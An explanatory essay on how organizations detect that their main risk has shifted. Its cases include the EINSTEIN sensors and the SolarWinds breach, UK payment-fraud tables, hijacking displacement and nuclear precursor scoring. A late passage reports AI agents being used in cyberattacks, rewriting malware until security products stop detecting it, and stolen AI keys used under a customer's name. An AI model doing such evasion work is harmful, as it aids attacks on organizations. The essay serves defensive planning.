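# How safety organizations notice that the main risk has moved elsewhere

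## Threat models, controls and how the main risk can move

An organization that guards against serious harm works from a picture of where harm will come from. A bank has one for fraud, a nuclear regulator for reactor accidents, and an AI developer for misuse of its models. Managers use this picture to decide where money and attention go. It goes out of date, sometimes because the protection worked. Much of what people know about how organizations notice that the main risk has moved comes from investigations into cases where they noticed late.

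One such case is EINSTEIN, a system the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started in 2003 to protect the networks of civilian federal agencies. *Information Security* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reports that DHS had spent more than $1.2 billion on the system by the end of fiscal year 2014. Its 228 sensors compared agencies' internet traffic with "signatures", which are patterns from previously identified attacks.

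GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service was inside the networks of SolarWinds from as early as January 2019. Many agencies used the Texas company's Orion software to manage their own systems. The intruders hid a backdoor in an Orion update. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, and the intruders then exploited a smaller, high-value group that included federal agencies. The update came from a supplier the agencies trusted, and no signature for the backdoor existed. The security firm FireEye uncovered the campaign after detecting an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, CISA (2021), the DHS agency responsible for EINSTEIN, wrote that the system monitored the network perimeter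 and was "not designed to detect an unknown threat".

It is a little unfair to single out EINSTEIN for missing the intrusion. CISA pointed out that commercial tools that don't rely on signatures missed it too, and its acting director told senators that FireEye had not used an intrusion detection system to find it, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Once private firms had supplied the signs to look for, EINSTEIN helped find more victims, a CISA official said in Federal News Network's *How CISA limited the impact of the SolarWinds attack*. A firewall blocking all outgoing connections would have done more. CISA agreed with Wyden that this would have neutralized the malware, and it had seen networks with that setting escape further harm. But it added that some agencies could not work that way and that the measure would not stop every kind of intrusion.

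### Residual risk and the main risk

A *threat model* is an organization's stated account of who or what could cause harm, by which route, and how severe the harm could be. A *route* is one way a harm can happen, such as theft with a forged card or a stolen password. A *control* is any measure people take to prevent, detect or limit a harm.

A threat model can identify the right adversary and still miss the route of attack. DHS officials told GAO's auditors that EINSTEIN's overall purpose was to protect agencies against hackers working for foreign states, who often use "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed). They also said that nobody can identify a zero-day until someone announces it. DHS therefore relied on a control that could not recognize these hackers' favored methods. The same audit included the abuse of trusted third parties in a list of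 common attack methods, almost five years before FireEye found the SolarWinds intruders using that route.

What matters for planning is the harm that gets past the controls. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *residual risk* as the portion of a risk that remains after security measures. To compare routes, an organization needs a number for each:

**residual risk on route *i* = attempts × (1 − share stopped) × loss per success**

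If attempts are counted per year, the result is an expected annual loss. The *main risk* is the route where this loss is largest. The formula adapts one in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), by Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND, a research organization. Their formula multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it does damage, and the expected damage. Most writers on terrorism risk use the same three factors, according to *Danger Zone*, the Combating Terrorism Center's review of more than 60 articles and reports.

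Suppose thieves can steal from a company by two routes, and its controls stop half of the attempts on each. Thieves try route A ten times a year, and each success costs the company £2m. They try route B twice a year, and each success costs £3m. The company then strengthens its control on A so that it stops 95% of attempts. Later, thieves switch four of their ten yearly attempts on A to B.

| Situation | Route A | Route B | Total | Main risk |
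|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 × 0.5 × £2m = £10m | 2 × 0.5 × £3m = £3m | £13m | A |
| Stronger control on A | 10 × 0.05 × £2m = £1m | 2 × 0.5 × £3m = £3m | £4m | B |
| Four attempts switch to B | 6 × 0.05 × £2m = £0.6m | 6 × 0.5 × £3m = £9m | £9.6m | B |

In the middle row, B becomes the main risk although nothing about B has changed. In the bottom row, B costs the company three times as much as it did, but the total is still lower than at the start, so the switching does not show that the control on A was a mistake. It could have been one if more thieves had switched. An attempt on A now costs the company £0.1m on average and an attempt on B costs £1.5m, so each thief who switches adds £1.4m. The new control saved £9m before anyone switched. Six switchers would bring the total to £12.4m, slightly below the starting total, and seven would bring it to £13.8m, above the starting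 total. These figures exclude the cost of installing the control.

A manager who saw only the figures for A would report a 94% fall in losses. The company's total fell by 26%.

The formula has limits, several of which RAND acknowledges. Each estimate applies to only one kind of target, attack and damage. Adding routes together assumes that they are independent, and adding deaths to money requires a judgment about how to weigh them. An average can also misrepresent a danger that is rare and extreme. The threat, here the number of attempts, is usually the least certain term because it depends on what attackers want and are able to do. It is also the term most likely to change when someone installs a control.

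### Four ways the main risk moves

**The old main risk shrinks.** The middle row of the table shows this case. No adversary has done anything new, so there is no incident to investigate, and only a comparison between routes would reveal the change. Because the change is good news, it is easy to leave alone. But the company should now direct further spending to B, since perfecting the control on A could save at most another £1m a year, while a 95% stop rate on B would save £2.7m.

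When a control blocks one route, adversaries can shift the harm to another route, target or place. Criminologists and security analysts call this *displacement*. RAND gave the example of terrorists who respond to new defenses in New York by choosing somewhere less protected. Loss records are needed to measure how much harm moves in practice, but the possibility alone makes any calculation that treats the number of attempts as fixed unreliable.

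*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how the main risk can move when an attacker learns more before choosing a target. Suppose an attacker can strike one of two ports. An attack has a 30% chance of success at the first and a 60% chance at the second, and a success kills a million people. The defender's budget can cut that toll to 100,000 at one port or to 200,000 at both. The usual reasoning is that the attacker will pick the second port, so the defender should spend everything there. But suppose the attacker finds out beforehand whether an attack on the second port would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, in which case he attacks the first. Defending only the second port then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. The defender's probabilities were sound as far as they went, but they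 didn't account for what the attacker would learn before choosing.

Brown and Cox also describe an attacker who knows the defender's ranking of likely attacks and avoids those at the top because he expects guards there, which makes the ranking wrong. They use deliberately simple examples to show that this is possible, and make no claim about how often attackers behave this way. The fixed-attempts formula may work well enough for a thief who tries whatever is nearest.

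**A control can become less effective when the environment or the technology changes, even if it runs exactly as before.** EINSTEIN 2, which matched traffic against signatures, dates from 2009. As more of the traffic entering and leaving federal networks became encrypted, the system could examine less of it. GAO's *Information Security* (2018) listed the inability to scan encrypted traffic among the system's remaining limitations, and in 2021 CISA told Wyden that EINSTEIN 2 no longer gave it the visibility it needed. The spread of encryption helped protect agencies, but it also weakened their monitoring without any attacker having to defeat the control.

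**Activity moves to a place the controls do not cover.** Federal agencies adopted cloud services, which run on other companies' computers. The 2016 GAO audit found that DHS had not yet defined requirements for detecting threats that enter or leave cloud providers. In 2018, fewer than half of the agencies that used cloud services told GAO they monitored those services. According to CISA, the SolarWinds intruders took email and other data from Microsoft Office 365 cloud environments as well as from agencies' own networks.

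Here the people who move the risk are mostly employees doing their jobs. *Analysis of affordance, time and adaptation*, a paper on industrial systems, argues that risk analysts have paid much attention to how attackers adapt and very little to how legitimate operators do. Staff and whole organizations adjust to security measures over time, and sometimes the adjustment cancels a measure's effect or shifts the risk elsewhere. For example, an engineer who finds the approved file system slow might send drawings from a private account, and the approved system's security record would still show no problems.

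### Noticing the move and revising the threat model

Someone in an organization can see that the main risk has moved while the organization's plans stay the same. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) draws a distinction that helps separate noticing the move from changing the plans. Chris Argyris, a Harvard scholar of organizations, compared ordinary correction to a thermostat that turns the heat on and off to keep a room at 68 degrees. He called this *single-loop learning*, which corrects errors without changing the underlying instruction. *Double-loop learning* also involves checking whether 68 is the right setting. An organization that guards against harm does single-loop learning when it improves a control on a known route, and double-loop learning when it changes its account of which routes matter.

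After GAO's 2016 audit of EINSTEIN, DHS accepted all nine recommendations. One asked it to link EINSTEIN's signatures more clearly to public lists of software flaws. DHS issued instructions showing analysts how to tag signatures for this purpose, and GAO marked the recommendation as implemented. The repair was sensible, and it kept the existing approach of matching known patterns.

Others at DHS had already planned a capability to detect malware inside agencies' networks, but GAO found that nobody had written the requirements for it. GAO also reported that a separate DHS program to help agencies monitor their networks from within was behind schedule in 2018. DHS had therefore noticed the risk inside agency networks, and had begun to act on it, years before the breach. But CISA did not describe itself as "urgently moving" detection from the perimeter into those networks until after the breach,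 when it had $650 million of new money to speed the change.

One possible explanation for why the larger revision is so much slower comes from Argyris, who thought that errors become harder to identify and correct when the remedy would call an organization's objectives into question, or when "someone or some department is going to get in trouble". He also argued that management information systems, quality control and audits are all designed for single-loop learning. One of his cases was a large newspaper whose senior managers treated one another as rivals and insisted that a tighter financial information system would cure the problem. A year after they installed it, some errors had gone, but the harder ones were hidden inside the new system. This evidence comes from organizations that Argyris studied and advised, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is. The pattern does fit DHS, where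 a program with a projected lifetime cost of $5.7 billion relied on defending the perimeter.

Single-loop work is enough for most errors, and an organization that reopened its threat model after every incident would get little else done. The problem comes when an organization treats a successful repair as evidence that the main risk hasn't moved. According to The Watch, a CISA official said in December 2024 that upgrades had eliminated the weaknesses the SolarWinds hackers exploited. Even if that is right, it concerns a route that attackers had already used.

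### Why measurement follows existing controls

A control that detects threats also records what it detects. Staff count the blocked emails and alerts, and the organization bases its view of the threat on those counts, even though routes without a control produce no such records.

DHS reported three performance measures for EINSTEIN, and GAO found that none of them gauged how well the system worked. The first was the share of agencies' internet traffic that its sensors monitored, which was about 88.5% in fiscal year 2014. The second was how quickly DHS told agencies about incidents it had detected, which it did within 30 minutes for 259 of 297 incidents. The third was the share of *known* malicious traffic that the system blocked. All three could have looked good throughout the SolarWinds intrusion, because an attack without a signature would not have counted as a detected incident or as known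 malicious traffic.

EINSTEIN looks less effective when it is measured against a total that comes from another source. GAO found that EINSTEIN's signatures gave some coverage for 29 of 489 published flaws in five common programs. At a Senate hearing in October 2018, Ron Johnson, the committee's chair, said that EINSTEIN had detected 379 of 39,171 federal incidents since April 2017, as The Washington Times (2018) reported. That is about 1%, though the test is harsh because DHS never meant EINSTEIN to be an agency's only protection. Even so, this measure is more useful to a planner than the speed of notification.

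An organization may not have even a rough total for routes outside its controls. CISA had long advised agencies to segment their internal networks so that an intruder who got into one part could not easily reach the rest. When Wyden asked what percentage had done so, CISA replied that it had no data. In 2018 the federal chief information officer produced a legally required report on agencies' defenses against intrusion. GAO found that the report left out whether EINSTEIN could detect advanced persistent threats, the skilled and patient attackers who were the reason for having it.

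The two-route company would have the same problem if it had sensors only on A. After the thieves switched, its records would show about six attempts a year on A, nearly all of them stopped. The company would learn about thefts on B only from its losses, and some losses are easier to notice than others. When money is stolen, it is missing from an account and a customer complains. But stolen information is still there after the thief has copied it, so the victim may have nothing to report. About 22 months passed between the earliest known breach at SolarWinds and FireEye's discovery.

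## Loss records that show harm moving to another route

An organization that records its losses by route can find that harm has moved to another route, even when its detection systems missed the move, if someone compares the routes. The comparison needs amounts as well as shares, because a route's share can rise while its losses fall. Criminals who used stolen card details to buy things by phone, post or internet caused 54% of fraud losses on British payment cards in 2008, according to MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS*. By 2010 the share was 62%, according to industry figures that PYMNTS printed. Over the same period, the money lost this way fell by almost a third, from £328.4m to £226.9m, but its share rose because losses on the other routes fell faster.

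Loss amounts can also mislead, since losses tend to grow with business. To detect displacement, a planner looks for one route where losses fell after a new control and another where they rose more than they would have without it. Nobody can observe what losses would have been without the control, so most disagreement about displacement is over how to estimate them.

### Metal detectors and other hostage-taking

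The economist William Landes found in a 1978 study that hijackings became far rarer after US airports installed metal detectors in 1973. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler wanted to know what the would-be hijackers did instead. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders explains their reasoning that terrorist groups economize on scarce resources much as firms do, so if one type of attack starts to require more resources, they should switch to similar types.

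To test this, Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, took quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and separated the attacks by type. They combined two statistical methods. A *vector autoregression* predicts each type of attack from recent numbers of every type, which allows for the fact that attacks come in waves and that one type may replace or accompany another. *Intervention analysis* adds a variable that switches on when a policy starts. With only two types of attack and one quarter of memory, the combined model would look like this, leaving out random error:

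**hijackings = a + b × last quarter's hijackings + c × last quarter's kidnappings + d × D**

**kidnappings = e + f × last quarter's kidnappings + g × last quarter's hijackings + m × D**

D is 0 before airports install detectors and 1 afterwards. A negative d together with a positive m points to substitution. The other terms let an effect build up. For example, with the invented values d = −6, b = 0.4 and c = 0, hijackings are 6 below their original level in the first quarter, 8.4 below it in the second, and eventually 10 below it.

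Enders and Sandler examined six policies this way. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* reports that metal detectors reduced both hijackings and attacks involving diplomats. Over the same period, kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside, increased. Some types of attack were therefore substitutes for hijacking, while others rose and fell with it.

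The fall in hijackings is better established than the rise in other types of attack. A systematic review that Public Safety Canada summarized also concluded that detectors reduce hijackings, but said only that there "may" be displacement to other types of attack. It found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. In the model, D also picks up the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time as the detectors were introduced, and the data include only five years from before 1973.

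Enders and Sandler counted attacks, but the main risk depends on harm, which a ranking by number of incidents can miss. NSF, the US science funding agency, reported that Sandler later concluded that when terrorists bypassed protected facilities and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people.

### British payment fraud since chip and PIN

British banks and shops replaced the signature with a chip and a four-digit PIN. The scheme started on 1 January 2005 and became compulsory in equipped shops on 14 February 2006, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. It made it harder for thieves to use lost, stolen or copied cards in British shops, but it didn't protect remote purchases, where no terminal reads the chip.

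The yearly figures are in millions of pounds. The earliest come from the industry's own tables, as printed by Electronic Payments International and PYMNTS. The Global Treasurer's *UK Fraud Data Shows Increases in 2013* (2014) and Finder's *Credit card fraud statistics* fill some of the gap before 2016, the first year covered by the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade association for British banks. The last column shows authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks an account holder into sending the money. Dashes in that column before 2020 mean there are no comparable APP figures, and the other dashes mark figures missing from these sources.

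| Year | Remote purchase | Counterfeit card | All card fraud | APP fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 150.8 | 129.7 | 504 | – |
| 2005 | 183.2 | 96.8 | – | – |
| 2006 | 212.7 | 98.6 | – | – |
| 2007 | 290.5 | 144.3 | – | – |
| 2008 | 328.4 | 169.8 | 610 | – |
| 2009 | 266.4 | 80.9 | – | – |
| 2010 | 226.9 | 47.6 | 365.4 | – |
| 2011 | – | – | 341 | – |
| 2012 | 246.0 | – | 388.3 | – |
| 2013 | 301.1 | – | 450.4 | – |
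| 2014 | – | 47.8 | – | – |
| 2015 | – | 45.7 | – | – |
| 2016 | 432.3 | 36.9 | 618.1 | – |
| 2017 | 408.4 | 24.2 | 565.4 | – |
| 2018 | 506.4 | 16.3 | 671.4 | – |
| 2019 | 470.2 | 12.8 | 620.6 | – |
| 2020 | 452.6 | 8.7 | 574.2 | 420.7 |
| 2021 | 412.5 | 4.7 | 524.5 | 583.2 |
| 2022 | 395.7 | 4.7 | 556.3 | 485.2 |
| 2023 | 360.5 | 4.7 | 551.3 | 459.7 |
| 2024 | 412.5 | 3.9 | 592.5 | 484.0 |
| 2025 | 423.5 | 4.7 | 594.9 | 576.4 |

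Between 2004 and 2008, losses on lost and stolen cards halved, from £114.4m to £54.1m, while remote-purchase losses more than doubled. Some thieves probably did switch from shops to the internet, but these totals can't separate the effect of this switch from the growth of online shopping. Remote purchase was already the largest type of card fraud in 2004, before chip and PIN began, and it had grown by 24% that year. The industry attributed that growth to the number of businesses starting to sell by phone and online (The Register, 2005). Remote-purchase losses then grew by 21% in 2005 and 16% in 2006, and didn't jump until 2007, when they grew by 37%.

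Counterfeit cards are a better case. Losses fell by a quarter in 2005, then climbed to a new high in 2008. Criminals copied the magnetic stripe that UK cards still carried and used the copies in countries that had not yet adopted chips. American Banker's *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections* describes the criminals as going around the chip. Online shopping can't explain this rise, because it came from the same crime, committed with the same stolen data. The route mostly closed once more countries adopted chips, and by 2025 counterfeit losses were down to £4.7m.

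Card fraud reached a record total in 2008, but it had fallen as a share of card spending. MPA gives the rate as 0.14% in 2004 and 0.12% in 2008. The total rose because people were using cards much more.

A bank reading these tables would have seen by March 2006 that the mix of fraud was changing, but spending on controls was slow to follow. *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, suggests that this was because of who bears the losses. Losses from fraud in shops tend to fall on banks, which are few and influential, and chip and PIN, which targeted that fraud, cost £1–2 billion. Losses from remote-purchase fraud fall mostly on a large number of merchants, and it attracted comparatively little investment. The post also notes that if banks' terms made customers liable for online payments, some of the fall in recorded losses after 2008 may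 be losses that customers bore instead.

Banks later added one-time passcodes to online purchases, but UK Finance reports that criminals now talk customers into revealing the codes. The average loss per remote-purchase case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled, to 3.2 million. The total lost therefore hardly changed, so this route got worse when measured by victims but not when measured by money.

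In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the real customer passes the bank's checks and makes the payment, so the fraudster doesn't need the passcode. APP losses overtook remote purchase losses in 2021. In the first half of 2026, APP losses rose 22% on a year earlier to £316m, while losses from all unauthorised fraud fell 2% to £343.5m, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

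Harm has also moved within APP fraud. UK Finance separates scams in which a criminal diverts a payment meant for someone else, such as a solicitor, from scams in which the victim pays the intended person for something fake. When its figures are added up, losses from diverted payments fell from £220m in 2020 to £139m in 2025, while losses from fake sales, investments, romances and prizes rose from £200m to £437m. Banks' main tools are warnings and a check that the account name matches the intended payee. These can catch a diverted payment, but they do little when the victim trusts the person named on the account.

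Displacement would produce this pattern, but so would different criminals discovering that social media advertising is a cheap way to find investors. The loss tables don't track individual criminals from one scam to the next, so they don't show which happened. The difference may not matter much when deciding where to put the next control, but it matters a lot when judging whether the old control was worth having.

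Loss figures can sometimes put a rough limit on how much harm has moved to another route. Since October 2024 banks have had to reimburse many APP victims, but the rules exclude international payments and transfers within the same bank. The consumer group Which? pointed to sharp rises in both in 2025, but together these account for only about £22m of that year's £92m increase in losses. Losses through Faster Payments, the ordinary domestic bank transfers that the rules do cover for individuals and the smallest businesses, rose by £77m. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported that an independent evaluation found the policies reduced fraud losses in their first year. This can be consistent with the rising total, because losses can rise even when a policy keeps them below the level they would otherwise have reached.

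### How often crime moves

The card and hijacking cases are famous, which makes them a poor guide to what usually happens. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) looked for more typical results in evaluations of *situational crime prevention*, meaning measures such as better locks or lighting that make a particular crime harder. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, they started with more than 200 evaluations, of which 102 had checked whether crime moved elsewhere or benefits spread. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each of the 574 observations in those 102 evaluations was consistent with either effect.

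They found displacement in 26% of the observations and the opposite, *diffusion of benefits*, in 27%. In diffusion, crime also falls at targets the measure did not protect. A burglar who knows that some houses on a street have new locks, but not which ones, may avoid the whole street. When displacement did occur, it tended to be smaller than the gain from the measure, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. In the earlier example of the company with two routes, this would mean that only a few thieves switch.

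This is good evidence that blocked crime does not always reappear. It is weaker evidence about any one control, and the Center treats the percentages as a general guide. "Consistent with" is a weak standard of evidence in either direction. Evaluators can also find movement only in the places and types of crime they count. If a car thief gives up on a guarded car park and takes up card fraud, evaluators who check only nearby car parks will miss the change and conclude that the guarding worked.

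Fraudsters and terrorists may also switch more readily than the offenders in most of these evaluations. A fraud gang, for example, can try a new scam on a thousand people within a week without travelling. Nobody in these studies tested that explanation, but it is a reason to be careful about applying the 26% to organized adversaries. Before installing a control, planners can identify the most likely alternative routes and start counting losses there, so that they have a baseline for comparison if their guess about displacement is wrong.

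### How soon a count can show a change

Annual tables are a slow way to find out that a route has become more dangerous. An organization with its own incident log can check every month with a *cumulative-sum chart*, which adds up small excesses that look harmless one at a time. The user chooses λ0, the normal average number of incidents a month, and λ1, a raised average that would be worth acting on. Each month the user updates a score S:

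**S = max(0, previous S + count − k), where k = (λ1 − λ0) / ln(λ1/λ0)**

When S reaches a chosen threshold, someone investigates.

The value of k comes from comparing how probable the month's count is at the normal rate, λ0, and at the raised rate, λ1. If incidents occur independently at an average of λ a month, the probability of exactly x incidents is e^(−λ) × λ^x / x!. The logarithm of the ratio of the raised-rate probability to the normal-rate probability is x × ln(λ1/λ0) − (λ1 − λ0). This is positive when x is above k, which is evidence for the raised rate, and negative when x is below k, which is evidence against it. S adds up this evidence, measured in incidents. The floor at zero prevents a long quiet period from delaying a later alarm.

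Suppose the normal rate is 2 a month and the user wants to detect a rise to 4. Then k is 2 / ln 2, or about 2.9. Monthly counts of 2, 1, 3 and 2 leave S at or near zero. If the next four counts are 4, 5, 4 and 4, S rises to 1.1, 3.2, 4.3 and 5.4. No single month's count is alarming, but S has passed a threshold of 5. After the rate doubles, S rises by about 1.1 a month on average, so it reaches 5 in roughly four to five months.

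A lower threshold gives an earlier warning and more false alarms. Rounding k to 3 makes S a whole number, and one can then calculate the averages exactly:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Average time to detect a rise from 2 to 4 a month | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| S reaches 3 | 3.3 months | 3 years |
| S reaches 5 | 5.2 months | 16 years |
| 7 incidents in a single month | 9.0 months | 18 years |

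Waiting two more months makes false alarms about five times rarer, which is usually worthwhile. The single-month rule is a poor choice because it has nearly the same false-alarm rate as a threshold of 5 but takes almost twice as long to detect a change. Even if each chart gives a false alarm only once every 16 years, a company that keeps separate charts for 20 independent routes would get one about every nine months. The right threshold depends on the cost of a needless investigation and on how much the company loses in each month of delay.

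The method assumes that incidents are independent and that the amount of business is steady. If one gang commits forty thefts in a week, the alarm will go off even without a lasting change in the rate. If the number of customers doubles, the user has to double λ0 and λ1, or the growth in customers will set off the alarm.

This method is slow to detect a change in the rate of rare disasters. Suppose a disaster normally happens once every five years, or 0.2 times a year, and the rate doubles to 0.4. Then k is about 0.29, and S rises by only 0.11 a year on average. Even with a threshold of just 2, the alarm would take about 18 years, and about seven disasters would have happened by then. A more sophisticated chart would not solve this, because so few events provide too little information. This is one reason industries with rare accidents also study near misses, which are more common.

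### When there have been no losses at all

The record for the most feared route often contains no events, but that only puts an upper limit on their rate. According to a statistical shortcut called the *rule of three*, after *n* trials without an event, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

If each trial has probability *p* of an event, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with having seen nothing. For small *p*, this is −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. The same rule works for time, so ten years without a disaster are compatible with a rate of up to 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. An AI developer whose staff review 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no serious misuse can rule out a rate above about 3 in 1,000, which would still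 allow 3,000 cases in a million conversations.

This assumes that someone would have noticed the event. If reviewers recognize only half of the misuse they see, the limit doubles to 6 in 1,000. If they could not have recognized any of it, no limit can be calculated. EINSTEIN could not recognize the SolarWinds intrusion, so its lack of alerts put no limit on the number of intruders.

### Categories, delays and blind spots

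Loss counts deserve some suspicion, partly because they depend on how the reporting form groups losses. Counted as a single route, APP fraud has been Britain's largest type of payment fraud since 2021. But if it is divided into UK Finance's eight scam types, remote-purchase fraud is larger than any of them. It cost £423.5m in 2025, compared with £221.5m for investment scams, the largest of the eight. Neither grouping is wrong, but they give a manager different answers about which route is the main risk. The series also can't show when APP fraud began to grow, because comparable figures start in 2020.

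Loss records also lag behind the fraud, and the lag is longest for scams that deceive victims the longest. UK Finance records a loss when a firm confirms the fraud. Victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realize what has happened, so many of the cases in the 2025 figures began earlier, and some of the scams that began in 2025 will be recorded in 2027.

Published figures can also change later. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reported that the number of APP cases fell by 20% in 2024, which UK Finance credited to better detection technology and more aware customers. UK Finance's 2026 edition puts the fall for the same year at less than 0.5%. UK Finance warns that it restates its data when it receives corrections or more information. A manager who had moved staff off APP fraud because of the first figure would have acted on a fall that had mostly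 not happened.

Losses can be small even when the threat is large. Cheque fraud cost £4.1m in 2025, the lowest figure on record, but banks stopped a further £107.4m, twice as much as the year before. Attempts are growing, so keeping losses low depends on the controls continuing to work. The report gives no equivalent total for stopped APP fraud payments, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the recent rise in APP fraud comes from more attempts and how much from banks stopping a smaller share.

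Comparing records from different collectors helps an analyst decide where to look next. In the first half of 2026, UK Finance's count of unauthorised fraud cases fell by 17%. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that members of Cifas, a fraud-prevention organization, filed more than 220,000 cases over the same six months, a record for a first half. Account takeover and identity fraud drove that increase. UK Finance counts a case only when there has been a loss, and its database covers payments, so one total can fall while the other rises without either being wrong.

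Computer break-ins are harder to count than missing money. The best-known attempt is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which draws on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and investigation firms. Intruders first got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, while abuse of stolen passwords and other credentials fell to 13%. This was the first time in the report's 19 years that the most common way in had changed, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

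Part of the drop in credential abuse comes from a change of categories. Security Point Break (2026) noted that Verizon began counting *pretexting*, where an attacker invents a story to win someone's trust, as a separate way in. Pretexting accounted for 6% of breaches. Adding all of that back to credential abuse would bring it to 19%, well below 31%, so the most common way in would still have changed.

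The cause looks more like a failure to keep up with patching than a new kind of attack. The median organization had 50% more critical flaws to fix than the year before. Organizations completely fixed 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as already exploited by attackers, down from 38%, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon's researchers gave more weight to this backlog than to attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

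An individual organization should be cautious about adopting the headline ranking. At manufacturers, 38% of breaches began with an exploited flaw and 13% with phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages. At banks and insurers, the shares were nearly equal, at 22% and 20%. The data are also old for this field. The breaches happened between late 2024 and late 2025, so some were about a year and a half old when Verizon published in May 2026.

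That delay matters most for AI, because the tools changed a great deal in the meantime. In Verizon's data, the median attacker who used AI got help from it with 15 documented techniques, and fewer than 2.5% of observations of AI-assisted malware involved uncommon techniques. This suggests that AI was mainly helping attackers along routes that defenders already knew.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes operations that the AI developer disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities). In most of the cyber operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.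 In November 2025, Anthropic had described one suspected state-sponsored group working this way. By September 2026, it had found the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

Anthropic links a Russian espionage group that attacked more than 20 organizations to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the hackers behind the SolarWinds intrusion. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware. If one had, the agents rewrote the malware until nothing detected it, then put it back into use. Defenders who match known patterns used to gain some time with each new signature, because attackers had to build new tools by hand. If other groups can automate this too, the share of attacks that a signature system stops will shrink faster after each update, and last year's effectiveness figure will be too high.

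A planner can't treat Anthropic's report as a loss record, though, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical. The report therefore establishes that a route exists. To show that the main risk had moved there, a planner would need to know the total number of operations, how much harm they did, and how both had changed since the last count. Scams that use AI in ordinary ways could be doing more damage than all the espionage, and selecting for novelty would leave them out.

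Anthropic also sees only what people do with its own models. An attacker who switches to a model running on his own computer disappears from its records, just as one who gives up does. Verizon's figures on AI may not offer much of an independent check, because Anthropic was one of its partners for the 2026 edition, according to Passwork, a password-management company. Even on a monitored service, activity can be logged under the wrong name. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's AI access key from one of the company's software suppliers and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations under a legitimate customer's name.

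## Near misses that reveal an uncovered danger

US power reactors have had one severe accident in the past fifty years. Because such accidents are so rare, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also studies accidents that began and then stopped. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It is a *precursor* if it includes part of the sequence that leads to a known kind of accident, such as damage to a reactor's core.

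### Scoring an accident that did not happen

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor program began in the summer of 1979. Its analysts first select events from the reports that plants must by law file when safety functions fail. NRC inspectors work permanently at every site, so a plant that failed to report would probably be caught. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, called compliance "virtually absolute". Reviewers drop about 85% of the reports at the first screening.

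The analysts place each remaining event on an *event tree*. The tree starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of grid power, and branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works. Every path ends with either a safe reactor or a damaged core.

Then they calculate how likely the event was to go on to damage the core. They mark whatever broke as broken. Everything else keeps its usual probability of failing, even though it worked on the day. The result is the *conditional core damage probability*:

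**score = sum, over every path to core damage, of the probability that all the remaining safeguards on that path fail**

Some faults come to light without any disturbance, like a pump that turns out to have been broken for months. For these the score is the added risk:

**score = (core-damage rate with the fault − normal rate) × time the fault lasted**

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* uses these thresholds:

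| Probability of core damage | Label |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress |

For disturbances, the lowest threshold is higher at some plants, which keeps routine shutdowns off the list.

### A storm in Iowa

On 10 August 2020 a windstorm hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa and damaged all six power lines connecting it to the grid. The reactor shut down automatically and two diesel generators took over. About ten hours later, storm debris in the cooling water clogged a strainer and reduced the flow to one of the diesels. Operators opened a bypass, both diesels kept running, and grid power returned after about 25 hours. Inspectors found no violation that was more than minor.

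NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) nevertheless put the chance of core damage at 1 in 1,250. The analysis treated the grid power, the clogged strainer and a fire pump undergoing maintenance as failed, and left the diesel generators at their normal failure rates. About 35% of the risk came from a single scenario in which both diesels fail, both of the steam-driven pumps that keep water over the core fail, and nobody restores power within 30 minutes.

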